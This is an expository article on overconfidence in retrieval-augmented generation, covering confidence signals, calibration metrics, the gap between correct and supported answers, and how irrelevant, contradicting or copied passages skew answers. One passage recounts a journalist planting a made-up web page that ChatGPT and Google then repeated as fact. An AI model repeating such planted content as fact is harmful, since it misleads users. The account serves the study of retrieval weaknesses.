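# Overconfidence in retrieval-augmented generation: reliance on too few sources and claims that outrun the evidence

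## What retrieval-augmented generation is and when it counts as overconfident

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a document collection or the web along with each question it is asked to answer. Without these passages, the model answers from model memory, meaning what it learned in training, which may be out of date and which readers cannot look up. The passages add newer or more specialised material and give readers something to check the answer against. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting, educational chatbots and summarising financial reports among the uses of RAG. Another example is the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results.

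A RAG system is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its accuracy or its retrieved passages justify. A system that attaches "95%" to every answer but is right half the time is overconfident relative to its accuracy. A system that reports a disputed date as settled is overconfident relative to its evidence, even if the date turns out to be right. Establishing the first kind takes many answers, because one wrong answer at 95% proves little, but comparing a single answer with its passages can reveal the second.

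### One question through the pipeline

The bridge in this example is invented. A user asks when it opened. Long before the question arrives, the system has cut its documents into short pieces and turned each piece into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Ni and colleagues call this stage indexing. When the question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too and fetches the *k* pieces whose vectors lie nearest. With *k* = 3 it gets these:

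- Passage 1, from a local history website, gives the opening year as 1932.
- Passage 2, from a travel blog, also gives 1932. The blogger copied the date from the website.
- Passage 3, from the city archive, gives 1934.

In the augmentation stage, the system then adds the three passages to the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. In the generation stage, the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose it answers "The bridge opened in 1932 [1][2]", with a stated confidence of 95%, and that the archive is right.

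Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, write the same process in two lines:

$$\mathcal{P} = R(q, D) = \{p_1, \dots, p_k\}, \qquad (\hat{a}, \hat{c}) = f(q, \mathcal{P})$$

Here *q* is the question, *D* the document collection, *R* the retriever and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of passages. The model *f* returns an answer $\hat{a}$ and a confidence $\hat{c}$ between 0% and 100%. The notation does not record where a passage came from. Passages 1 and 2 enter the prompt as two items, although the date they give comes from a single source. The retriever selected all three passages because they resemble the question, which does not indicate whether they are true.

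Citation markers such as "[1][2]" are part of the output, and they do not prove that passages 1 and 2 produced the answer. With a commercial product, outsiders may not know what was in the prompt. When the AI start-up Oumi studied Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and early 2026, its staff had to assume that the model had received the cited text fragments with their page titles and addresses. They acknowledged that it might also have drawn on sources that Google did not show.

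Real cases can closely resemble the bridge example. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes an Overview that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day. The Overview linked to three pages: a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact one, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The Overview gave only 1987 and did not mention the conflicting date.

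### Four things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least four quantities, all of which appear in the literature review of *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025).

Stated confidence is the probability that the model writes beside its answer, such as the 95% above. Getting it takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, including those that companies offer only through an interface. But the model generates this figure as text, just as it generates the answer, and the figure can be nearly the same for every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises earlier results in which small instruction-tuned models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, were asked simply for a percentage. They gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

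Token probability comes from inside the model. Before each token the model computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the product over the tokens $y_t$ of the answer is the probability of the whole:

$$p(\hat{a} \mid q, \mathcal{P}) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, \mathcal{P})$$

If the model gave "1932" a probability of 0.7, the token confidence in that year is 0.7, whatever percentage it wrote afterwards. Longer answers score lower because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often correct for length, for example by using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Many companies do not release token probabilities, so outsiders cannot compute the score for those companies' models.

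To measure agreement among repeated answers, the system asks the model the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness. If eight of ten answers give 1932, the agreement is 0.8. Dates are easy to compare, but comparing longer answers requires deciding when two wordings mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a popular variant, groups answers by meaning before measuring how scattered they are.

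Many readers see only one of these signals, the tone of the prose. A single word can change that tone, as when "the bridge opened in 1932" becomes "the bridge probably opened in 1932". To quantify such differences, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on a meta-analysis of how people read hedging words, which places 35 common expressions on a scale from "impossible" to "definite". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a second language model estimates from the hedging words how likely each statement is to be true. That model consistently gives "almost certain" higher scores than "unlikely".

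So one answer about the bridge could have confidence scores of 95%, 0.7 and 0.8 and also be worded as a flat assertion, and a paper that calls the system "confident" may mean any of these. Researchers have not settled which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison that favours stated confidence over sampled probabilities, another that favours token confidence for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement over stated confidence. It also finds that the ranking can change with how the comparison is measured, even for identical answers.

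### Correct and supported

An answer is correct if it is true, which in practice means that it matches a reference answer. It is supported if it follows from the retrieved passages, whether or not they are true. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls these properties factuality and faithfulness, and criticizes many hallucination detectors for conflating them. In the bridge example, we also assume that the bridge is a steel arch, that the mayor opened it, and that no passage mentions either fact.

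| | A passage supports it | No passage supports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "The bridge opened in 1934" (passage 3) | "The bridge is a steel arch" (model memory) |
| **Incorrect** | "The bridge opened in 1932" (passages 1 and 2) | "A film star opened the bridge" |

It is harder to tell whether a claim is supported when passages disagree, since each of the two years appears in at least one passage. A claim such as "all records give 1932" is unsupported on any reading of the three passages.

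A claim that is supported but false (the lower left cell) is easy to produce on purpose. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own website that ranked him first among tech journalists in a hot-dog-eating contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, both ChatGPT and Google repeated the ranking as fact. A rival reporter then tried to displace him with a page of her own and failed. Germain guesses that repetition helped him, because his BBC article restated the claim while calling it untrue and a few blogs had picked it up.

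Many answers fall in the upper right cell, correct and unsupported. Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google Search and found that about 91% of the AI Overviews it could assess in early 2026 contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited pages. According to the Miami Herald text, 85% of answers were correct in an earlier October run on an older Google model, and 37% of those correct answers lacked full support. By February, 91% were correct and 56% of those lacked full support. The share of answers both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40% while accuracy rose.

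An Overview counts as correct if it answers the question correctly, but it counts as supported only if its sources back every claim, so one unsupported detail can make a correct answer count as unsupported. AI models did the judging, including one of Oumi's own products, and the hand check that Oumi describes for support covered 25 accurate Overviews. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Even with these limitations, the gap between 91% and 39% probably would not disappear, but its exact size deserves little weight.

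Fadeeva and colleagues found a similar gap when they checked individual claims. In long answers from a small Llama model, 91.0% of the claims were true, but 37.3% were supported by the retrieved passages. The low support is partly due to their prompt, which told the model to draw equally on the passages and on its own knowledge. The result still shows that an unsupported claim can be true.

### Three measures of calibration

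Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

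The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

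$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

For example, a system might give ten answers, six with a confidence of 0.9 and four with 0.6. Three of the six are correct, as are two of the four. The ECE is 0.6 × |0.5 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. For the Brier score, each answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 if correct and 0.81 if wrong, and each answer at 0.6 contributes 0.16 if correct and 0.36 if wrong. The total is 3.5, or 0.35 per answer.

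AUROC compares each of the five correct answers with each of the five wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 6 of the 25 pairs, and 13 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (6 + 6.5) / 25 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

The three numbers are easier to read beside two variations that also have five correct answers in ten:

| Ten answers, five correct | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
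|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six (three correct), 0.6 on four (two correct) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on six (five correct), 0.6 on four (none correct) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An ECE of 0.28 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 28 percentage points on average. ECE has no sign, so an underconfident system could score the same. Here the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the error is overconfidence. An AUROC of 0.5 means that a user who trusted the 0.9 answers and double-checked the 0.6 answers would gain nothing from choosing that way. In the second row the ECE is just as bad, but that policy would work well. The third row has a perfect ECE, but its confidences don't help a user decide which answers to check. Correcting the original system's confidences to match its accuracy would produce the third row, because its 0.9 and 0.6 answers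 are both right half the time. Rescaling can repair a confidence score that already tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones, but it cannot add that ranking if it is missing.

The Brier score responds to both faults, so it is a reasonable single summary but doesn't show which fault caused a poor score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it, along with other measures, to compare confidence signals in open-weight models. Agreement among samples had the best Brier score but required about ten times as much computation.

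Liu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each answering from three retrieved passages. Averaged over four question sets, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the model and the retriever. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer anywhere. This rule is lenient, since "1932, though the archive has 1934" would pass if either year was the reference answer.

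None of the three formulas includes the passages. Replacing "correct" with "supported" in the definition of $y_i$ may completely change whether a score counts as well calibrated. Fadeeva and colleagues used AlignScore, a small model that estimates how far a text supports a claim. Its scores had an ECE of 0.05 when treated as probabilities that a claim was supported. They had an ECE of 0.40 when treated as probabilities that a claim was true, on the long answers of the small Llama model, where most claims were true but most were unsupported.

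### "Overconfidence hallucination" and its two causes

The survey *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) defines an overconfidence hallucination as a response that presents "uncertain or nuanced information as absolute fact". Elsewhere it extends the term to incorrect information delivered with unwarranted certainty. In the survey's example, a user asks how to lose weight. One reference lists exercise, another lists diet, metabolism and medical conditions, and the model answers that exercise is the only way.

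They trace such answers to over-reliance on specific references and a mismatch between the certainty of the response and that of the references. Their remedies are corrections after generation and prompts that ask for hedging. The weight-loss answer has both faults, but they can occur separately. "Exercise helps people lose weight" would be modest and well supported, but it would still ignore the second reference. "Exercise is the only way" would overstate the first reference even if the retriever had returned nothing else.

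Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole problem to the generator, the model that writes the answer. That seems right for mismatched certainty but is too narrow for over-reliance, because when a retriever returns both a website and a copy of it, the prompt is skewed toward that source before the model starts writing.

In the bridge example, each cause needs its own test. "The bridge opened in 1932 [1][2]" passes a comparison with its cited passages because both give that year. To test whether the answer depended on one source, someone has to remove the website and its copy, run the question again, and see whether the answer changes to 1934. "All records agree that the bridge opened in 1932" fails a comparison with the retrieved passages because passage 3 contradicts it. If the model adds from memory that the bridge is a steel arch, the comparison also exposes that addition, though removing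 passages may not change it.

Even a claim that passes the comparison may be false. Fadeeva and colleagues split the probability that a claim is true into two branches:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{supp})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{supp}) + P(\text{unsupp})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsupp})$$

In an example with invented numbers, the retrieved text has a 0.95 chance of supporting the claim that the bridge opened in 1932. Because two independent sources disagree about the year, the claim might have a 0.5 chance of being true if it is supported and 0.2 if it isn't. Its overall chance of being true is then (0.95 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.2), or about 0.49. A system that based its confidence on support alone would report 95%.

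Their experiments confirm the separation between support and truth. On the long answers of the small Llama model, AlignScore distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones with an AUROC of 0.86, but among the unsupported claims it distinguished true from false with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. The probability that the model gave a claim once the passages were removed had AUROCs of 0.27 for support and 0.67 for truth on the same two tests. Only about 6% of the claims were false, so the figures for truth are rough.

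In another experiment, on short questions, GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible errors such as altered dates and places. Discarding the least supported answers then improved accuracy no more than discarding answers at random.

A comparison's reliability also depends on which passages it includes. Zhao and colleagues observe that many methods verify a response against only one source or a handful of references, and so risk missing contradictions. A checker given only passage 1 would accept 1932, and it would still accept 1932 if given passage 2 as well.

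## Why retrieved text raises confidence more than accuracy

Retrieved passages usually make a language model more accurate, often by more than they raise its confidence. Confidence rises relative to accuracy mainly when the passages lack the answer or disagree about it. Accuracy then stays level or falls, while confidence holds steady or rises. Every RAG system retrieves such passages at times, because a retriever set to fetch the three nearest passages will fetch three even if none contains the answer.

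### Calibration with and without passages

The average ECE above 0.4 that Liu and colleagues found for every model hides large differences between question sets. They used 800 questions from each of three sets and 150 from a fourth, Bamboogle. The passages came from Wikipedia through two retrievers: BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, which compares vectors. This table gives the lowest and highest ECE across the four models and both retrievers:

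| Question set | Kind of question | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Natural Questions | Real search queries | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | Needs facts from two documents | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step questions | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The answer format probably explains much of the low ECE on StrategyQA. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right about half the time, so even a constant 90% confidence would exceed its accuracy by only about 40 points. On Bamboogle, a guess is almost always wrong. An ECE of 0.76, if it comes entirely from overconfidence, means at most 24% of the answers were correct. The models were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones on StrategyQA, where AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.62.

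The wording of the prompt made little difference. Liu and colleagues tried three standard ways of asking for an answer and a confidence, and none brought any model's average ECE below 0.4.

These figures show that the models were overconfident with passages in their prompts. They don't show that the passages made them so. For that, one needs the same models without passages, which Liu and colleagues provide in an appendix. Average ECE over the four question sets, with the same plain prompt, was:

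| Model | No passages | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.538 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.576 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.563 | 0.418 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.548 |

Retrieval improved average calibration in all four models. The exception was StrategyQA, where ECE was higher with passages in seven of eight comparisons, though mostly by a few hundredths or less. Liu and colleagues suspect that passages bring out a model's related knowledge and help it detect the limits of what it knows. They did not test this, and a simpler explanation would also fit. If a model is highly confident in every answer, any passage that turns a wrong answer into a right one shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy, even if the model is no better at detecting those limits.

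### Confidence in answers that are wrong

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that web search makes models severely overconfident. Their pilot study tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, the researchers told it in the prompt that it could use a tool. In the third, they had also trained it to use the tool over several steps through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. The tool was search for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs Python programs, for mathematics.

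They compared the settings by mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP):

$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \hat{p}_i$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the confidence the model assigned to its answer to question *i*, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ contains only the questions it got wrong in all three settings. Each cell below lists accuracy, then MCIP.

| Question set | Tool | Memory only | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
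|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

Confidence in the wrong answers rose at each step with search and fell at each step with code. Xuan and colleagues report that both the rise and the fall between the first and third settings are statistically significant.

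MCIP has an advantage over a plain average of confidence because it uses the same questions before and after search. Search removes the easier errors, so the wrong answers that remain come from harder questions. Comparing all wrong answers before and after would therefore mix the change in confidence with the change in which questions are answered wrongly. MCIP also focuses on the questions that search failed to fix, which matter most for overconfidence.

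But MCIP leaves out correct answers, so it cannot show whether calibration got worse overall. Suppose the model was as confident in its right answers on Natural Questions as in its wrong ones. Its confidence would then exceed its accuracy by 72 points from memory (88 − 16) and by 52 points with search and training (95 − 43). Calibration would have improved even though MCIP rose, which is compatible with the drop in average ECE that Liu and colleagues found. MCIP also does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence in the right answers had climbed from 0.88 to 0.99, users could pick out the wrong ones more easily than before.

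A user who gets one of the remaining wrong answers is still worse off, because it now comes with 95% confidence instead of 88%.

The contrast between search and code is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Xuan and colleagues attribute it to search returning noisy text, whereas a program either runs or fails and gives the same result each time. But they used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. Instructions to use code also lowered accuracy on all three mathematics sets, by almost 15 points on MATH-500. Some of those programs may have crashed, and an error message is an unusually clear sign that something is wrong. The experiment would be more convincing if it had varied the noise within one tool, for example by comparing a good search engine with a bad one.

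Other work on search agents is consistent with the pilot. Xuan and colleagues cite two benchmarks on which agents with tools had higher calibration errors than language models alone. One is BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of hard questions for web-browsing agents. Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful. Liu and colleagues note that BrowseComp also covers ways of choosing among several answers by confidence, such as weighted voting. Voting depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it can work even when all the confidence scores are far too high.

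### Passages that do not help

To find out which types of passages cause harm, Liu and colleagues built the prompts by hand. They gave a model either one passage containing the right answer or that passage plus two others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three types of added passages, all about as long as the correct one. Irrelevant passages had nothing to do with the question. Related passages shared its subject, people or theme but did not contain the answer. Contradicting passages gave a plausible wrong answer.

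The figures below are the average expected calibration error (ECE) over the four question sets. The ranges show how the average varied when the researchers put the correct passage first, second or third.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| With two related passages | 0.139–0.145 | 0.127–0.137 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.162–0.164 | 0.116–0.124 |
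| With two contradicting passages | 0.445–0.525 | 0.462–0.509 |

Related and irrelevant passages modestly worsened ECE and harmed ranking somewhat more. With irrelevant passages, Llama's AUROC fell from 0.68 to between 0.53 and 0.56. Liu and colleagues report that both kinds of useless passage raised the models' average confidence, but they show the increase in a chart for two question sets without giving a figure, so its size is uncertain.

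The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relevance, because the prompt with only the correct passage contains one passage and the others contain three, which also changes the prompt's length. A model's confidence might rise because the added material is irrelevant, because there is more material of any kind, or because three passages look more like normal search results. Liu and colleagues vary the order of the passages and the wording of the prompt in their appendices, but they don't compare one correct passage with three correct ones.

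Some of their other results suggest that the number of passages alone doesn't determine calibration. In a separate test, they mixed correct, contradicting and useless passages. With a plain prompt, Llama's ECE on Natural Questions was 0.465 with three passages, 0.389 with four and 0.371 with five. All four models had lower ECE with five passages than with three on both question sets they tried. However, the proportions may have changed with the number of passages, and a smaller share of contradicting passages could produce the same drop.

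Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran a very similar comparison on medical examination questions and got a different result. They used 2,206 four-option questions from MedMCQA, each with a written explanation of the right answer. They gave a model no document, the explanation alone, the explanation with two documents from unrelated questions, or three unrelated documents. They measured confidence as the token probability of the model's top option, rescaled so that the four options added up to 1, rather than asking the model to state a percentage.

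Ozaki and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting the two by accuracy gives the overall averages below, for documents placed before the question. Each cell shows confidence, then accuracy, both in per cent.

| Model | No document | Explanation alone | Explanation and two unrelated | Three unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 57, 52 | 96, 86 | 96, 85 | 85, 52 |
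| Qwen2.5 14B | 61, 49 | 81, 89 | 80, 88 | 59, 47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63, 60 | 81, 90 | 78, 86 | 66, 46 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40, 38 | 50, 73 | 51, 75 | 39, 32 |

Phi-3.5 is the clearest example of text raising confidence without raising accuracy. Three documents about other medical questions raised its confidence from 57% to 85%, while its accuracy stayed at 52%. Qwen2.5 72B became overconfident mainly because its accuracy dropped by about fifteen points, while its confidence rose by only three. The remaining two models changed little.

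Adding two unrelated documents to the explanation did not raise confidence by more than a point in any of the four models, whereas Liu and colleagues saw a rise in both of theirs. Confidence did rise by about two points in Meditron, a medical model, while its accuracy fell from 68% to 54%. The two studies differ in their models, questions and kind of confidence, so one can't say which difference matters. Together, they show that more text does not always raise confidence.

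When the prompt included the explanation, three of the four models were underconfident, Llama 2 by more than 20 points. But the explanation came with the question and was written to justify the right answer, so it is more like an answer key than a typical search result.

Ozaki and colleagues interpret these data more favourably. They say that unrelated documents rarely increase confidence, and that Phi and Qwen can judge whether a document is relevant to the question. Their evidence includes entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. On the questions Phi got right, the explanation reduced entropy from 0.93 to about 0.05, but unrelated documents also reduced it, to between 0.24 and 0.34. Phi did distinguish the two kinds of document, but it still became much more certain when given unrelated ones.

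Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59% to 21% whichever documents it received, even the explanation of the right answer. A problem with the prompt format seems a more likely cause than what the documents said, which is a reason for caution about the whole set-up.

### Passages that contradict one another

Contradicting passages did far more harm than irrelevant ones in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The models were about as confident with one correct and two contradicting passages as with the correct passage alone. ECE rose because their accuracy fell sharply. If confidence stays the same and ECE rises from 0.09 to about 0.5, accuracy has fallen by roughly 40 points, assuming the model was overconfident in both cases.

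A careful reader would lose confidence when the retrieved passages conflict. Liu and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the home planet of an alien in an episode of *The Simpsons*. One passage gave the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two invented passages gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. The model chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence, even though it wrote that the passages conflicted and described its confidence as moderate for that reason. Someone choosing among the three answers at random would be right a third of the time.

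The damage was greatest on StrategyQA, where ordinary retrieval had produced the lowest ECE. With contradicting passages, ECE ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for Llama and from 0.60 to 0.67 for the DeepSeek model. AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, well below 0.5, so the models tended to be *more* confident when they were wrong. The question format may again explain this. Two contradicting passages can give different wrong answers to an open question, as in the *Simpsons* example, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so both passages must support it and they outnumber the correct passage two to one.

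The same is true in the bridge example, where a website and a blog that copied it outnumber the archive. A model that counts passages would be most confident where an error has spread. The StrategyQA results are consistent with counting passages but do not establish it, because Liu and colleagues did not compare two agreeing wrong passages with two disagreeing ones on the same questions.

When every passage supported a wrong answer, Llama's average expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0.78. A system built to favor retrieved text over model memory will follow false passages when they all agree, and nothing in the prompt would indicate the error. Its confidence was therefore not clearly unreasonable given the evidence it had, even though its accuracy didn't justify it.

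These tests don't show how often this happens in practice. Liu and colleagues used Gemini to write deliberately misleading passages for the controlled test, and they acknowledge that real retrieval errors are more varied. In their tests with ordinary Wikipedia retrieval, they did not record how many prompts contained a contradiction. The ECE of about 0.5 in the controlled test therefore applies only to questions with planted contradictions, and is not an estimate of how much contradictions worsen calibration in an average RAG system.

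### A case where search seemed to cure overconfidence

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC grades its confidence in many of its statements from low to very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. The models were shown the statements without their grades and asked to supply them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with it. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 45.0% to 88.3%, and its tendency to grade too high fell from 0.27 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 3.

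Search probably found many of the grades themselves. The IPCC prints each grade in brackets at the end of the sentence, and its reports are public, so a search for the sentence could also return its grade. Lacombe and colleagues instead take the result to mean that models need better access to evidence more than longer reasoning. Their paper describes no check for whether search returned the grades and no attempt to block the reports from the search results.

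Another result in the paper makes a lookup more plausible. The researchers trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on other graded statements from the same reports (the data set holds almost 7,800), and its accuracy was only 53.7%. Since RoBERTa still got nearly half the statements wrong after this training, it would be surprising if reading general evidence about the climate raised accuracy to 89%. Repeating the test with the IPCC's own pages excluded would settle the question.

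Even without this problem, the task differs from the others in this section because a model that grades an IPCC statement is estimating how sure the experts were. The experiment did not measure the model's confidence in its own answer. If search did return the printed grades, the result still shows that a model can carry over a source's level of certainty when the source states it in a fixed vocabulary.

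The part of the study without search is more directly relevant to whether extra text raises confidence. Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash write different amounts of reasoning before it gave a grade. Its average grade was 6% above the experts' average with no reasoning and 21.3% above with up to 384 tokens of it. On a second task, grading the evidence that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. The model wrote the reasoning itself, and it contained no new evidence.

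On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to a peak of 45.0% with a short reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget, 24,576 tokens. With 300 statements, differences of three or four points could be chance. The results therefore only weakly support the broad claim that more reasoning always hurts, but the increase in the grades is larger and appears on both tasks.

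### Possible causes

Liu and colleagues propose that models treat additional text as additional evidence, even when it is irrelevant. Phi-3.5's response to unrelated medical documents fits this explanation well, and Gemini's inflated grades after longer reasoning may be a related effect. Most of the other medical results do not fit. Llama 3.1 8B's results don't fit either: its average ECE was 0.27 when it received only irrelevant passages, about half of the 0.54 it had with no passages. The prompts in those two tests may have differed, so the comparison is loose, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any text inflates confidence. A proper test would vary the number and relevance of passages separately while keeping total length the same. It would compare one correct passage, three correct passages in different words, and one correct passage beside two irrelevant ones.

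Another proposed explanation is that agents overestimate their abilities simply because tools are available, and Xuan and colleagues cite preliminary findings that they do. In their own pilot, however, access to a code interpreter lowered confidence, which is evidence against the effect holding for all tools. Tool use also can't explain the Phi-3.5 result, because that model was given the documents in its prompt and never ran a search. Having a tool could still contribute to the effect of search on agents. To test this, one could give an agent a search tool that returns nothing and compare its confidence with that of the same model without the tool.

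Training may also contribute to overconfidence. Search-R1, the method Xuan and colleagues used to train their search agent, rewards answers that exactly match the reference and correctly formatted sequences of steps. It penalizes a wrong answer stated with 95% confidence no more than one stated with 20%, so it doesn't encourage the model to express doubt. On Natural Questions, prompting the model to search raised MCIP by 0.022, and training raised it by a further 0.047. On HotpotQA, however, the two steps contributed about equally, and training with code lowered MCIP on all three mathematics sets. Xuan and colleagues later added stated confidence to the reward and cut ECE by up to 68%. This shows that rewards can affect confidence, but not that the original reward caused the rise.

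A fourth possibility is that retrieved text does not inflate confidence, because stated confidence starts near the top of the scale and barely responds to the prompt. In the pilot, the 3-billion-parameter model had a confidence of 0.88 in its wrong answers to Natural Questions before it was given any passages. If confidence hardly moves, calibration improves when passages help and deteriorates when they mislead, and both happened in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. This explanation accounts for the largest effect in the section, the harm from contradicting passages, more simply than the others do. It does not account for Phi-3.5's jump of 28 points, but that jump was in option probabilities, which can vary more than a percentage the model writes by default.

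## How one source comes to decide the answer

Source dominance occurs when one source determines the answer even though other retrieved passages contradict it or don't address the question. It can begin during retrieval, before the model reads anything. If the system in the bridge example fetched two passages instead of three, it could fetch only the website and the blog that copied it. The model would never receive the archive's date, and 1932 would look well supported and undisputed.

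*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's own answer-writing search tool, shows how much can depend on this selection. It compared repeated runs of the same queries and found that nearly all the variation between runs came from the retriever. For large communities, 89.6% of the pairs of runs that retrieved identical sources also produced nearly identical text. For small communities the figure was 74.8%, and it fell to 0.01% when the two runs retrieved different sources. The audit covers one product and compares whole sets of sources, so it cannot show that a single post decided an answer.

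### Position in the prompt

The order of the passages can affect how much each one influences the answer. Most current language models process each token using only the text up to that point, and they also receive information about each token's position. *RoToR* (2025) cites earlier work that traces order effects to both features. Retrievers usually put the best match first, so any advantage from being first gives the top-ranked passage more influence.

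Experiments have given conflicting results about which position in the prompt favors a passage. Earlier work described a U-shape, in which models use the beginning and end of a long prompt better than the middle. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports an advantage only for the first position, in five open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters answering questions that combine images and text. A second passage containing the answer added little if it came later in the prompt. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse from a side experiment with two 8-billion-parameter models, in which a passage with a wrong answer was placed first, second or fourth in a set of four. Both models adopted the wrong answer most often when that passage came last, 4 to 12 percentage points more often than when it came first, though the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

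There is also reason to doubt that being listed first gives a document a fixed advantage. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimates how much each document contributed to an answer. When the documents came in ranked order, and the prompt described them as ranked, the first ones contributed most. When the documents were shuffled, the contributions spread evenly across positions, which would not have happened if the first position had a fixed advantage.

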